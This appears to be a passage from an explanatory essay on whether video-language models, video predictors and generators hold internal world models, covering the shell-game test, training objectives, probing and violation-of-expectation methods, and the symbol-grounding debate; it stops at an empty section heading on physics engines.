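# Whether video-language models build an internal world model that language can be grounded in, and how to test it

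## How these systems work and what an internal world model would be

A video-language model is an AI system that takes a video and a written question as input and answers in words. It can describe a cooking clip, count the cars in a street scene or name the person who left a room first. Researchers disagree about how it does this. Some think the model keeps an internal record of where things are and how they change, and that its answers depend on that record. Others think it matches patterns, reproducing pairings of pictures and sentences from its training. The same question arises for two kinds of system that learn from video but don't answer questions. Video predictors fill in hidden parts of a video, and video generators produce new footage.

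The shell game is a small example of the problem. A ball goes under one of three identical cups, a dealer swaps the cups two at a time, and the player must point to the cup hiding the ball. Liu and Lee (2026) built a computer-rendered version in *Can Vision-Language Models Solve the Shell Game?* Each clip lasts about twelve seconds, with two seconds to show where the ball is, followed by five two-second swaps.

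Every frame of the shuffle shows three cups that look the same, so no single frame shows where the ball is. A viewer who saw the start and the end but missed the middle could only guess. Suppose the dealer picks each swap at random from the three possible pairs. Two of those pairs include the ball's cup, so after one swap the ball is equally likely to be in any of the three places, and further swaps leave the odds unchanged.

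To find the ball, a viewer has to track the cups as they move, which is possible only if the frames come often enough. Liu and Lee require that no cup move more than half the smallest gap between cups from one frame to the next, so that a viewer can tell which cup went where. At two seconds per swap, this means at least one frame per second. The cups must also be opaque and identical. Otherwise a viewer could find the ball by appearance, without tracking the cups. The models that Liu and Lee tested in early 2026 scored close to the one-in-three guessing rate.

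### Video-language models

*LLaVA-OneVision-2* (2026) describes the design that open video-language models of about eight billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) now share, which consists of a visual encoder, a connector and a language model. Before any of these run, the system keeps between 8 and 32 evenly spaced frames of the clip and discards the rest. For a twelve-second shell game, 8 frames means one every second and a half, which is too few to follow the swaps, but 32 would be enough.

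The visual encoder is usually a transformer, a type of neural network that works on a sequence of tokens, each of which is a list of numbers. In every layer, each token takes in a weighted mixture of the others, an operation called attention. *ViViT* (Arnab, Dehghani and colleagues, 2021), an early video transformer, describes two ways of turning a video into tokens. The simpler way cuts each frame into small square patches and makes one token per patch, so each token covers a single instant. The other cuts the video into tubelets, blocks that span several frames as well as an area of the picture. A clip of 16 frames at 256 by 256 pixels, cut into tubelets of 2 frames by 16 by 16 pixels, gives 8 × 16 × 16 = 2,048 tokens, each of which can carry a little motion.

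Kim, Kim and Choi (2026) point out in *V-JEPA-LM* that if an encoder processes each frame separately, playing a clip backwards gives the same tokens in a different order. No single token then carries information about the direction of time, so the language model has to work it out by comparing tokens at different positions.

The connector, or projector, converts visual tokens into the format the language model uses for words. In Qwen3-VL, a family of open models, a small network merges each two-by-two block of visual features into one token of the right size, according to the Qwen team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025). The system also writes a time in ordinary text, such as "3.0 seconds", before each group of frames. The language model then receives a long sequence of visual tokens with time labels, together with the question.

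From there the system works like any other language model. It computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word), chooses one, adds it to the sequence and repeats. In the notation of *VideoLatent* (2026), the quantity it computes is

P(yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁, V, Q),

where V stands for the visual tokens, Q for the question and y₁ … yₜ₋₁ for the answer so far. Training uses videos and images paired with captions, or with questions and answers, and adjusts the parameters to minimise

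− Σₜ log P(yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁, V, Q).

This sum is small when the model gives high probability to the words that a person (or another model) wrote. The Qwen team first trains the connector alone on about 67 billion tokens, then trains all the parts together on about a trillion. Video makes up only a small part of the data in this second stage.

The training loss is computed over text, so a network can predict a caption such as "a man plays a shell game" equally well whether or not it has followed the ball. Kim and colleagues argue that most captions and questions name only a few attributes of a clip, and that a single frame is enough for most of them. Tracking would lower the loss only where some text depends on it. A network trained on text could still learn to track, since a record of the scene may well help it predict many different sentences about the scene, but the objective does not require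 this. Some developers have begun to add a visual term to the loss. *Mid-Training Language Models on Raw Video* (2026) describes an extra training phase in which the language model predicts the features of the next visual token, with no text involved.

### Video predictors

Training a video predictor requires no captions. The system hides part of a clip, and the network learns to reconstruct that part from the rest. Predictors differ mainly in what they reconstruct.

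VideoMAE, by Tong, Song and colleagues (2022), reconstructs pixels. It minimises the average squared difference between the true and the predicted values over the hidden region Ω:

L = (1/|Ω|) Σ (I(p) − Î(p))², summed over p in Ω.

Neighbouring video frames are nearly identical, so a network can lower this loss by copying a hidden patch from the frame before or after. To make copying harder, Tong and colleagues hid 90 to 95% of each clip and used "tube masking", which hides the same positions in every frame so that a patch that does not move has no visible copy. They then tested the trained networks on Something-Something V2, a collection of short clips of 174 actions in which motion matters. With 90% of the clip hidden, networks trained with tube masking reached 69.6% accuracy, and those trained with scattered random masking reached 68.3%. Networks trained by hiding 14 of every 16 frames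 reached only 61.5%. The gap between tube and random masking is small, but copying is a concern for every system discussed here, because a network learns whatever lowers the loss and copying may be enough.

V-JEPA 2, a predictor from Meta, reconstructs features: the lists of numbers that an encoder produces for each tubelet. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) trained it on more than a million hours of video. An encoder E processes the visible part x of a clip. A second network, the predictor P, receives the result along with markers Δ for the positions of the missing parts, and estimates the features there. The target comes from E′, a copy of the encoder whose weights are a slow-moving average of the encoder's own, applied to the full clip y:

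minimise ‖ P(Δ, E(x)) − E′(y) ‖₁,

that is, the sum of absolute differences over the hidden parts. Training does not adjust E′ directly to reduce this error. If it did, the encoder could "solve" the task by giving every clip the same features, which would be trivial to predict and useless.

The argument for predicting features rather than pixels is that much of the detail in a video is unpredictable. A pixel loss penalises errors in the position of every leaf on a tree. A feature loss allows the encoder to drop such detail and keep what it can predict, such as the path of a moving object. The loss does not guarantee that the encoder keeps the right things, including an object that has gone out of view, so what it keeps has to be tested.

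Engineers can also use a predictor's encoder as the visual encoder of a video-language model, as Assran and colleagues did with V-JEPA 2. The combined system has a second training objective, over text, so what is true of the encoder may not be true of the whole system.

### Video generators

A video generator produces footage from a text prompt, a first frame or a clip. Many current ones learn by removing noise. *Wan* (2025), the technical report on an open generator from Alibaba, gives the procedure in full. A separate network first compresses each training video into a smaller array of numbers, x₁. Training then draws an array of pure random noise of the same size, x₀, and a mixing level τ between 0 and 1, and blends the two:

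x(τ) = τ x₁ + (1 − τ) x₀.

At τ = 0.25 the blend is three-quarters noise. The direction that leads from noise to video is v = x₁ − x₀, and the network u has to estimate it from the blend, the mixing level and a numerical encoding c of the caption. Training minimises the expected value of

‖ u(x(τ), c, τ) − v ‖².

To make a new video, the system starts from noise and follows the estimated direction in small steps, typically about fifty.

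The variable τ measures the amount of noise, not time within the video. Wan processes all frames of a clip together rather than stepping through the scene from one moment to the next, and its attention runs in both directions, so later frames can influence earlier ones. If a cup tips over in the output and a ball rolls out, the network may have represented the ball under the cup, or it may have produced frames typical of clips with similar captions. The loss is low in either case if the frames look right.

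### State and world model

The state of a scene is the set of facts that determine what happens next, such as positions, contacts, motion and hidden contents. In the shell game, the state that matters is a single number, the position of the ball. The colour of the table is visible in every frame but is not part of the state.

Cohen and Mooney (2025), who test models on text and image versions of the game in *MET-Bench*, write this as a state that a series of actions updates. With s for the state, a for an action or event and o for what the camera records, the general form is

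sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, aₜ) and oₜ = g(sₜ).

The function f determines how the state changes. In the game, the ball moves with its cup if that cup is swapped and otherwise stays where it is. A ball that starts on the left and goes through the swaps left–middle, middle–right and left–middle ends up on the right. The function g produces the view, which usually leaves out part of the state, in this case the ball. Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026) explain in *World Models*, a survey of the field, that when the view is incomplete, a model has to infer the state from the whole history of observations and actions, not just the latest observation.

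A world model is an internal representation of the state together with a way of updating it as time passes or actions occur. In *The Nature of Explanation*, Craik (1943) proposed that one of the basic properties of thought is its power to predict events, and that an organism could do this by carrying a "small-scale model" of reality in its head. Such a model need not look like the thing it models. Craik's example was Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine of pulleys and levers that looks nothing like the sea but combines oscillations so that its output follows the water level. Similarly, a video system could represent a scene with any pattern of numbers that changes in step with it, not only with a picture or a map.

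Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) gave the term "world model" its modern use in machine learning, in their paper *World Models*. Their game-playing agent has three parts. A vision network compresses each frame into a short list of numbers z. A memory network with an internal state h estimates the probability of the next list given the current one and the action, P(zₜ₊₁ | aₜ, zₜ, hₜ). A controller with only 867 parameters chooses the action. In a car-racing game, a controller with access to z alone averaged 632, and one with access to both z and h averaged 906. The game counts as solved at an average score of 900. The memory had therefore kept useful information that was missing from the current frame. In a second game, Ha and Schmidhuber trained the controller entirely on the memory network's own predictions and then transferred it to the real game.

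Later writers have used the term more loosely. Zidan and colleagues note that reinforcement learning researchers often mean only a learned rule for the next state and a predictor of reward, while others mean a general-purpose simulator. Oh (2026), in *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI*, separates explicit world models, which have a dynamics function that one can run forward, from implicit ones, in which the regularities are somewhere in the network's internal representations. Ha and Schmidhuber's memory network is explicit, as is V-JEPA 2-AC, which Assran and colleagues made by training a new predictor on under 62 hours of robot video to estimate the features of the next frame from the robot's action. A standard video-language model has no such component, so any world model it contains is implicit and has to be found in its internal representations.

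An internal world model is hard to find partly because a system without one can give the same answers. For example, a shell game with five swaps has three starting positions and three possible swaps at each step, which makes 3 × 3⁵ = 729 different games. A table with 729 rows, one answer per game, gets them all right. The rule f needs only nine entries, one for each combination of ball position and swap. Both give the same answers on every five-swap game, so those answers can't show which one a system uses. The rule also works for games with six swaps, but the table has no entries for them.

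A neural network does not store such a table, but it can rely on regularities that are limited in the same way. If people who film cup games tend to leave the ball in the middle, "middle" will be a good answer only on similar videos. In practice, state and surface regularity differ in degree and range, and the difference is visible only on cases that training did not cover.

### Three ways to look for state

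The most direct method is question answering. An experimenter shows the model a video, asks questions whose answers depend on the state, and counts correct replies. This works on any system that returns text, including commercial ones whose internals are closed, and it is the only one of the three methods that tests the words themselves. However, a model can get the right answer from a cue unrelated to the state. Gao, Pi and colleagues (2025) tried to limit this in *Do Vision-Language Models Have Internal World Models?* by using simulators to produce wrong options that look nearly right. If the true sequence is a starting state, an action and a result, one wrong option shows the result of a different action from the same start, and another shows the result of the same action from a different start. A model that picks whatever looks plausible will often choose a wrong option.

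Violation of expectation compares a model's surprise at possible and impossible events. It comes from research on infants, who cannot answer questions but look longer at some things than at others. In 1985 Renée Baillargeon, Elizabeth Spelke and Stanley Wasserman showed five-month-olds a screen swinging back and forth through a half circle until they lost interest. The experimenters then placed a box behind the screen. In one event the screen hid the box as it rose, then stopped where the box should have blocked it. In the other it swung all the way back, through the space that the box occupied. The infants looked longer at the impossible event, even though they had already grown used to the full swing. Baillargeon and her colleagues took this as evidence of object permanence, which means treating a hidden object as still existing in a definite place. For a video predictor, prediction error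 takes the place of looking time. The network predicts the next stretch of a clip, and the experimenter measures the distance between the prediction and what follows. The clips come in matched pairs. In the IntPhys collection, which Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026) use in *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, the possible and impossible versions diverge at a single frame, where for example an object vanishes or a cube turns into a cone. The test suits predictors well because it needs no words and no extra training. A video-language model that outputs only text has no prediction error for the next frame, so an experimenter has to ask it in words whether the event was possible.

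The remaining approach is to train a probe, a small classifier that reads a fact, such as the speed of an object, from the network's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. *Tracking Is Not Permanence* (2026) uses the same general idea to read a hidden object from V-JEPA 2's predictions. A successful probe shows only that the information can be read from the activations, and the model may still answer incorrectly. Kim and colleagues tested this with 540 questions about relative speed, each with three options, and a video-language model built on a V-JEPA encoder using the usual captions and questions. A probe on the encoder's features gave the right answer 87% of the time, while the model was right 34% of the time, which is about chance.

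To learn whether a network uses the information, experimenters change its activations and check whether the output changes as predicted. Joseph and colleagues did this with attention heads, the units that mix tokens, about a third of the way through the encoder. When they suppressed the part of these heads' computation that links nearby places and moments, the network became much worse at separating possible from impossible clips, but its recognition of still images hardly changed. If both abilities had declined, the result would be weak evidence that these heads matter for physics in particular. They also tried to alter the direction of motion that the network represents, and found that they had to change dozens of dimensions together. A network's record of state, if it has one, can be spread across so many dimensions that changing just one will not reveal it.

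## The case for tying language to a learned model of the physical world

Some researchers hold that a system should get the meanings of physical words from a model of how the world changes, and that it should learn this model by predicting events rather than by reading about them. The case has four steps, which different authors supply:

1. Words are about things and events, and the relations between words do not settle which things and events those are.
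2. Pairing words with pictures settles some of this, but many words describe changes, relations and facts that no single picture shows.
3. A network that predicts physical change well has to keep track of the facts that those words describe.
4. Designers should therefore attach language to such a network.

The verb "open" and the preposition "under" show what each step adds.

### Words that lead only to other words

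A dictionary might define "open" as "not closed" and "closed" as "not open". Someone who knew no English could follow such entries forever without learning what the words refer to. Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, made this point with a Chinese dictionary written entirely in Chinese. An adult might just manage to learn Chinese from it, as cryptologists do with ancient scripts, by drawing on a first language and knowledge of the world. Harnad thought this would be impossible for someone with no first language, and he compared a purely symbolic computer program to that learner.

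A purely symbolic program handles tokens by explicit rules that depend only on the tokens' shapes. It can reliably turn "the box is open" into "the box is not closed", and a human reader can interpret both sentences. But the interpretation comes from the reader, which Harnad describes as "parasitic on the meanings in our heads". The symbol grounding problem is how to make the interpretation belong to the system itself.

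Harnad's proposed solution starts from the senses. A learner forms copies of the shapes that horses cast on its eyes, which let it judge how alike two horses look. It then learns from experience which features separate horses from mules and donkeys, and "horse" becomes the name of whatever has those features. The learner can then define new words by combining names in the pattern "an X is a Y that is Z". A foal, for example, is a horse that is young.

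*The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) explains that Harnad aimed his argument only at symbolic AI. He saw neural networks as a natural way to learn the distinguishing features. A language model is a neural network, but it is trained on words, and Bender and Koller (2020) made a separate argument for that case in *Climbing towards NLU*. They define meaning as a relation M ⊆ E × I, a set of pairs (e, i) that match an expression e with a communicative intent i, which is what a speaker wants to get across. They argue that a network trained on text alone cannot learn M because text contains expressions but no intents.

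They illustrate this with a clever octopus that taps a telegraph cable between two English speakers on separate islands. It learns to predict their replies so well that it can cut the cable and impersonate one of them. It manages small talk, but then the other speaker describes a coconut catapult and asks for suggestions. The octopus has never seen a coconut or a rope, so it can only send the kind of praise that followed similar messages. When she asks how to fight off a bear with some sticks, it has no useful answer. It might know that "she opened the jar" often comes before a mention of what was inside, and that people find things "under" other things by lifting them, but if it were shown two jars, it could not pick out the open one. Other researchers reply that the relations between words carry far more of their meaning than this example suggests.

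### What pictures leave out

Bender and Koller's argument, as it stands, does not apply to video-language models, because they learn from words together with images. Bender and Koller accept that a system could learn meaning from such data, to the extent that the data reflect what speakers intend. Anyone arguing for a model of the physical world therefore has to show that pairing words with images is not enough.

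The verb "open" is difficult because it names a change. Ma, Ding and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning Words by Simulating Worlds* that a child could not learn it from one image, because something has to be closed, an action has to occur, and the same thing has to end up open. A photograph of an open box could show a box that someone has just opened or one that never had a lid. "Under" is difficult because the fact it describes may be out of sight. After the shuffle in the shell game, the frame looks the same whether the ball is under the left cup or the right cup.

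Video supplies the missing evidence, since a clip can show the box before and after, and the ball going under its cup, but a network may not use it. A clip of a hand gripping a jar lid will usually have a caption like "a man opens a jar", so a network can learn to produce "opens" whenever it detects the grip, even when the lid is stuck.

*Experience Grounds Language* (Bisk, Holtzman et al., 2020) compares what a learner can get from five "world scopes" of experience, which run from small text collections through the Internet, perception and physical action to social life. One test question is whether an orange is more like a baseball or a banana. A learner with only Internet text may learn that oranges and baseballs both roll. A learner that also has images and video may notice that the orange is softer, but is likely to misjudge the forces involved, since people treat baseballs much more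 roughly. A learner that handles all three objects can tell that an orange has a similar weight and texture to a baseball but peels and squashes like a banana.

Another of their questions is whether a ceramic or a paper plate would make a better frisbee. They expected a learner that only watches to get this wrong. Today's language models can answer both questions, so neither works as a test any more, but they still illustrate the kind of knowledge at issue, which is knowledge of what would happen if someone did something.

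### What prediction requires

Suppose two boxes look identical, but earlier in one of the clips somebody glued the lid shut. A hand now pulls on each lid. The two futures, y₁ and y₂, differ. If a network's internal record is the same in both cases, it has to make the same prediction p for both, and whatever p is,

‖p − y₁‖ + ‖p − y₂‖ ≥ ‖y₁ − y₂‖.

If a network's record is the same for the glued box and the loose one, it makes the same prediction for both clips, and its average error is at least half the difference between the two futures. It can do better only if the records differ, so training it to predict rewards it for registering whether the box will open. The same reasoning applies to "under". When a hand lifts the left cup at the end of a shell game, a network that has lost track of the ball will, on average, predict less accurately whether the ball is there.

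This is a good argument, but it doesn't fully support the third step. The penalty depends on how often such cases occur in training. If few clips show anyone lifting a cup, a network loses little by ignoring the ball. For feature predictors such as V-JEPA 2, the penalty can also be small because y₁ and y₂ are outputs of a learned encoder. If the encoder gives both futures nearly the same features, the right-hand side shrinks towards zero and so does the penalty. The third step should therefore read "gains from keeping track" instead of "has to keep track", and experiments are needed to show how much a real network keeps track of.

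*A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022) proposes a research programme built on prediction. Its proposed agent has six modules, none of them specifically for language: perception, a world model, a cost module that scores how bad a situation is, an actor, a short-term memory, and a configurator that sets up the others for the task. The world model fills in facts that perception does not supply, such as the position of a hidden ball, and predicts what will happen next, including the effects of actions the agent is considering.

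The argument about language comes from LeCun's account of how infants learn. They learn early that the world has depth, partly because their view shifts when they move their heads. Depth lets them notice separate objects. They then learn that objects don't vanish or teleport, and later that unsupported objects fall. Knowledge of cause and effect builds on this, and language builds on that knowledge. On this account, a child learning the word "open" already knows what happens when a box is opened and needs only the name. LeCun adds that much common sense never appears in text, and in 2022 he concluded that language models had very shallow common sense. Models have improved a great deal since then, so that conclusion needs fresh evidence, but the claim about the order of learning does not depend on it.

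LeCun disagrees with Bisk and colleagues about whether watching is enough. LeCun wants machines to learn as much as possible by observation, because real-world trials are expensive and dangerous, and notes that infants in their first weeks learn mostly this way. Bisk and colleagues think a learner has to act, citing evidence that children have trouble transferring what they learn from books and tablets to solid objects. If a learner does have to act, a video predictor that has never moved anything would be an incomplete foundation for grounding a word like "open", however well it predicts.

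### Attaching the words

Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, use research on people to argue that language belongs at the edges of a system. They describe a word as an index into a codebook, a table that speaker and listener share. The sound "car" doesn't contain the meaning, so the listener has to supply it, and what listeners supply varies. In one study they review, 100 people had 5 to 13 measurably different meanings among them for a common noun such as "penguin", though each person assumed that others shared theirs. People with severe aphasia, who have lost most of their language, can still do arithmetic and reason about other people's minds.

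Xie and Alanwar conclude that a model should take in and produce language but need not use it as its internal representation. They also note that reasoning in the form of unlabelled numbers is much harder to audit than reasoning written out in words, which people can read. Their evidence supports separating language from the model's internal reasoning. It doesn't show that a physical predictor should do that reasoning instead, although they do hold that knowledge of physical causality has to come from perception and interaction.

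A system also needs a link between its world model and its language model. Bender and Koller imagine a model trained on English text and, separately, on a large set of photographs without captions. It could not say how many dogs in a picture are jumping, because nothing in its training connects the word "dog" to pictures of dogs. A world model and a language model with no link between them have the same problem.

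*PIGLeT* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2021) tested how much linking data such a system needs. It used THOR, a simulated house in which an agent can heat a pan, slice an apple or throw a vase, and each object has 42 attributes, such as its size, its temperature and whether it is broken. A small network of 17 million parameters learned physics from 280,000 changes in the simulator. It turns each object into a vector, combines these vectors with another for the action, and computes new vectors from which it predicts the updated attributes. Zellers and colleagues then used only 500 annotated examples to connect this network to a language model trained on Wikipedia and books. Given a sentence such as "the robot throws the vase", the language model produces the action vector, and the physics network predicts the result.

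The system receives the starting attributes and an English sentence, and an object counts as correct only if every predicted attribute is right. Thirty object types never appeared in the 500 annotated examples. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| System | All objects | Types in the annotated examples | Types left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGLeT | 81.1 | 83.8 | 80.2 |
| T5-11B, a text model about 100 times larger | 64.2 | 79.5 | 59.1 |
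| PIGLeT's language model doing the physics itself | 53.9 | 71.4 | 48.1 |
| Predicting no change | 25.5 | 29.9 | 24.0 |

PIGLeT and T5-11B perform similarly on object types that the annotated sentences covered, but PIGLeT does better on the others, where it could use what its physics network had learned in the simulator. Zellers and colleagues also retrained the language model on text from which they had removed every sentence that mentioned any of the thirty types. The system still predicted changes to mugs, one of those types, with 80% accuracy.

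The word "under" describes the relative position of two objects, which can affect what happens to them. For example, turning on a tap fills a cup only if the cup is under it. A version of PIGLeT that updated objects together scored 78.5% on the validation set, compared with 72.0% for a version that updated each object separately.

These results support attaching language to a learned physics model, with two reservations. First, PIGLeT learned from 280,000 physical changes and T5 only from text and the annotated examples, so the comparison cannot separate the benefit of the design from that of the extra experience. Second, the simulator supplied the state as labelled attributes rather than video, so its designers had already decided which facts matter. PIGLeT does not test whether a network can find those facts by predicting video.

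### Abstract words and the choice of variables

"Open" and "under" also have uses that involve little physics. People open bank accounts and work under contract, and no prediction about lids or cups can determine whether an account is open. Harnad's answer is that once some words are grounded in the senses, others can be defined in terms of them. *Hidden Structure and Function in the Lexicon* (2013) applies this idea to dictionaries, examining how many words a learner must know by other means before definitions can supply the rest. An opponent can reply that the smaller this core is, the more of language depends on relations between words.

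Bisk and colleagues suggest that metaphor can also connect language to the physical world. For example, "a distant concern" draws on the fact that faraway things have little effect on nearby ones. They explain other words through social interaction rather than physics, as when a toddler learns what "lame" means by saying it to someone and seeing the reaction. A model of the physical world could at best be part of such an account of meaning.

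Even for physical words, it is unclear which variables a model should represent. LeCun says that the relevant state depends on the task and leaves the choice to a module called the configurator, which he admits is the "most mysterious" part of his proposal. The distinctions a predictor needs also don't always match those in language. English uses "under" for both a ball beneath a cup and a ball beneath a table, but a predictor has to distinguish them because sliding the cup moves the ball and sliding the table does not.

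Verbs raise a similar problem. Ma and colleagues distinguish result verbs such as "open", "slice" and "fill", which describe an outcome, from manner verbs, which describe how an action unfolds. In their experiments, learning to predict how a scene looks after an action helped mainly with result verbs. Scrubbing and rinsing can leave the same clean plate, so a system would need to model the motion itself to learn the difference between them.

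### What should be built and what exists

The four steps support the claim that models should be designed so that language draws on a learned physical model. Whether current video-language models already work this way is a separate question that requires its own evidence. PIGLeT succeeded, but it has a physics network built in. If ordinary training on video and text produced the same tie between language and a physical model, there would be less reason to build a separate component.

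One way to test current models is to see whether their descriptions of physical change are coherent. *World Models in Words* (2026) describes an audit of vision-language models that checks whether a model's description of a change fits the image, whether the change makes physical sense, and whether the model's answer follows from it. A model that describes a lid closing and then reports the box as open is not answering from a single consistent record of the scene. Passing would be weaker evidence for such a record than failing is against it, since a model could learn from text alone to describe boxes coherently.

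Xie and Alanwar tested the link more directly by making words and images disagree. In six vision-language models, the influence of each cue rose with its reliability, but by only 11 to 82% as much as it would for an ideal observer, and many answers copied the text. They also tested a robot controller. In a scene where only the written instruction identified the task, the controller followed the instruction on 97% of trials. When they swapped the instruction in scenes whose layout had been enough to identify the task during training, it followed the new one on 0% of trials. It had learned to ignore the words in those scenes because they had added nothing to what it could see.

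## The case that language can do without one

Opponents of this view accept that a system could draw on a learned model of the physical world, but deny that it has to. Some think text already preserves most of what words mean, and others think words can refer to things the system has never seen. Engineers add that even when an answer depends on the state of a scene, a system can write that state down or hand it to a physics program, so its own network doesn't have to hold it.

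### Meaning as relations between concepts

Bender and Koller take their octopus's inability to recognize a coconut as a sign that it lacks the meaning of "coconut". Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, object that this assumes reference, the link between a word and the things it stands for, is the key to meaning. People understand "aphid-sized accordion" although no such thing exists. Nor does "treaty" simply stand for a piece of paper, since a treaty stays in force after somebody burns the paper.

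Their main example is the postage stamp. A country could make its stamps out of clear glass, or make them too small to see, or larger than a house for very large packages. People easily recognise all of these as stamps without having thought about them in advance, because they share the same role. Someone pays for the stamp, and it gets a letter delivered. When credit cards arrived, people knew at once that they could buy stamps with them, because they already connected "stamp" with "payment". In philosophy, conceptual role theory holds that a concept's meaning lies in its relations to other concepts, much as f = m·a relates force, mass and acceleration without quite defining any of them.

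Text could carry these relations because people used the concepts when they wrote it. Piantadosi and Hill support this idea with an analogy from the study of moving systems. The state of a pendulum consists of its angle and speed. If an instrument records only the angle θ, at intervals of length h, the speed is roughly (θₜ − θₜ₋₁)/h, so two successive readings are enough to recover the whole state. In 1980 Packard and colleagues showed that this sometimes works for more complicated systems too, where a record of one quantity over time reveals the geometry of a system with several. Text may likewise be a partial record of something richer. Piantadosi and Hill do not show that text meets the conditions for such a recovery, but the analogy is a reason to distrust intuitions about what cannot be learned from text.

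Piantadosi and Hill also concede that reference matters for some concepts, though they treat it as an optional part of a word's role. Models that learn from images as well as text match human judgements better than models that learn from text alone, and Piantadosi and Hill allow that the most human-like understanding may need both perception and action. On their account, the octopus knows part of what "coconut" means but lacks the part about how coconuts look.

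### Colour and direction in text-trained models

If they are right, a network that has read only text should contain the relations that hold among colours, directions and places. Several groups have tested this on models that are now old. In 2021 Abdou and colleagues found that text-trained models arrange colour words much as a colour space designed around human perception does. Liétard and colleagues estimated the coordinates of cities and countries from language models' representations and got better results with larger models. Gurnee and Tegmark later used linear probes to read the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of the open Llama 2 language models.

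Patel and Pavlick tested whether a model could use such structure. They drew small grids out of text characters, with one special character whose position illustrated a word such as "left" or "north-east". After a few examples, GPT-3 applied direction words to new grids, including rotated ones. It also did well when given some colour names with their numerical codes and asked for the codes of others. Smaller models could not generalise in this way on the grids.

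Later work compared language models with vision models directly. One method takes pairs of a word and a picture of the same thing. Write tᵢ for the language model's vector and vᵢ for the vision model's, and find the matrix W that minimises

Σ ‖W tᵢ − vᵢ‖².

If the map W also places words it was not fitted on near the right pictures, the two networks' representations are arranged similarly. In 2023 Li and colleagues found such maps between twelve models trained only on text and fourteen trained only on images, and the match improved with model size. Merullo and colleagues mapped in the other direction, from a vision model into the input of a language model, and often got accurate captions. Xie and Alanwar's 2026 review cites further evidence that larger vision and language models represent the distances between things in increasingly similar ways. One limit it cites is that language models'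 representations keep the boundaries of human categories but lose fine distinctions within them.

Those who want a physical model reply that the structure learned from text may be matched to the wrong things. A mirror-image map of Europe keeps every distance between cities, so distances alone cannot settle whether Lisbon is west or east of Madrid. Text does contain the sentence "Lisbon is west of Madrid", but something still has to fix which direction "west" refers to. The mathematician Max Newman made a more general version of this objection against Bertrand Russell in 1928. Fang (2026) applies it to language models in *Emergent Semantic Representations in World Models through Physical Interaction without Linguistic Supervision*, arguing that nothing guarantees that "above", learned from text, corresponds to a representation of space built by moving around.

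The objection is correct about relations on their own, but a few known positions, or anchors, are enough to answer it. On a flat map, the true positions of three cities that do not lie on one line rule out every mirror image and rotation. In a space of d dimensions, d + 1 such anchors are enough. Colour has three dimensions, so four well-chosen colours would do, which may be why GPT-3 needed only a few examples. Video-language models get a huge number of anchors because they train on words paired with pictures. Fang's experiment gives only weak support to the alternative. A small network learned by exploring a grid world at random, and a probe then read the direction it was facing with 64.7% accuracy, compared with 54.7% for the same kind of probe on an untrained network.

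For a video-language model, the relational view has a different gap. Text preserves general relations, such as that cups hide balls and that a ball under a cup moves with it, but not where the ball is in a particular clip. A network could have a perfect concept of "under" and still fail the shell game because it did not follow the swaps. Piantadosi and Hill's argument weakens the claim that "under" needs a physical model to have a meaning, but it does not explain how a system would find out what is under what in a given clip.

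### Reference without pictures

The philosophers Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière argue in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (final version February 2026) that reference is essential, but that a model can have it without seeing anything.

They first distinguish five things that people call grounding. A word's representation can be linked to sensory representations, to other words, to the common ground that speakers build up in conversation, to a database of facts, or to the thing the word refers to, which they call referential grounding. Only referential grounding explains how a vector for "dog" could be about dogs. Connecting it to a vector for a picture of a dog does not, because the same question arises about the picture's vector. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, agrees that referential grounding is the relevant sense, though he thinks the problem remains unsolved.

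Coelho Mollo and Millière then borrow two conditions for reference from the philosophy of mind. The state must carry information about the thing it refers to, as smoke carries information about fire. Evolution, learning or training must also have kept the state because it carried that information. This second condition makes error possible. A brain cell that evolution kept for detecting edges is in error if it fires when there is no edge, but smoke can't be in error about fire because it was never selected to indicate fire.

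Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a language model can meet the first condition indirectly, because the people who wrote its training text interacted with the world. Humans also rely on indirect links, since most people know about quarks and ancient cities only from books, diagrams and other people. For the second condition, they point to fine-tuning, the further training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot. Developers reward accurate answers, and accuracy depends on how the world is, so internal states that help produce true answers survive because of the information they carry. More tentatively, they suggest that predicting text may be enough in narrow domains. A network trained only to predict legal moves in a board game can end up tracking the board, since this helps it predict the next move.

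If this is right, a text-only model can refer to things, so pictures are not necessary for reference. They are also not sufficient. Training a network only to match photographs with captions corrects wrong pairings but not false claims about the world, so the network may represent nothing beyond patterns in pixels and words. Connecting a language model to a robot body does not help either if the robot's movements never affect the language model's training.

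Some philosophers reach a similar conclusion from the way speech communities pass down names. People can refer to Peano without having met him because others passed down his name, and Mandelkern and Linzen argue that language models may inherit reference in the same way. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes their argument and cites a 2022 survey in which about half of language-processing researchers agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

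Harnad replied to the first draft in a blog post, *Vector Grounding?* (2023). He agrees that a learner who has grounded a first set of words, which he and his colleagues had estimated at about 1,000, can learn the rest of a dictionary from definitions. But he argues that the learner has to ground the first set directly, by recognising and handling the things those words name. Harnad says blind people can learn about the visual world from what others tell them because their own experience already grounds enough of the words. He thinks an autonomous robot that learned to recognise and handle things would have a chance of meaning what it said, but a chatbot would not.

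The two sides are partly talking about different things. Harnad treats grounding as an ability, while Coelho Mollo and Millière ask what an internal state is about, and say explicitly that a state can be about something in a system that understands nothing. Harnad's reply therefore does not refute their argument, but it shows how little the argument establishes. Wojciech Kryszak, a reader of their 2026 summary, made the similar complaint that engineers also tune simple machine controllers so that their internal states guide successful behaviour. Video-language models meet half of Harnad's requirement, since they can recognise an apple in a clip but cannot pick it up.

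The selection condition matters for video because training keeps states that help produce the answers it rewards, and according to Kim and colleagues, most questions about a clip can be answered without tracking objects. The words "ball" and "cup" could then refer to balls and cups even if nothing in the network represented where the ball was. Coelho Mollo and Millière now see more promise in robot models whose training combines perception, action and success, because that training keeps some states because they help the models change the world.

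### State kept in a physics engine

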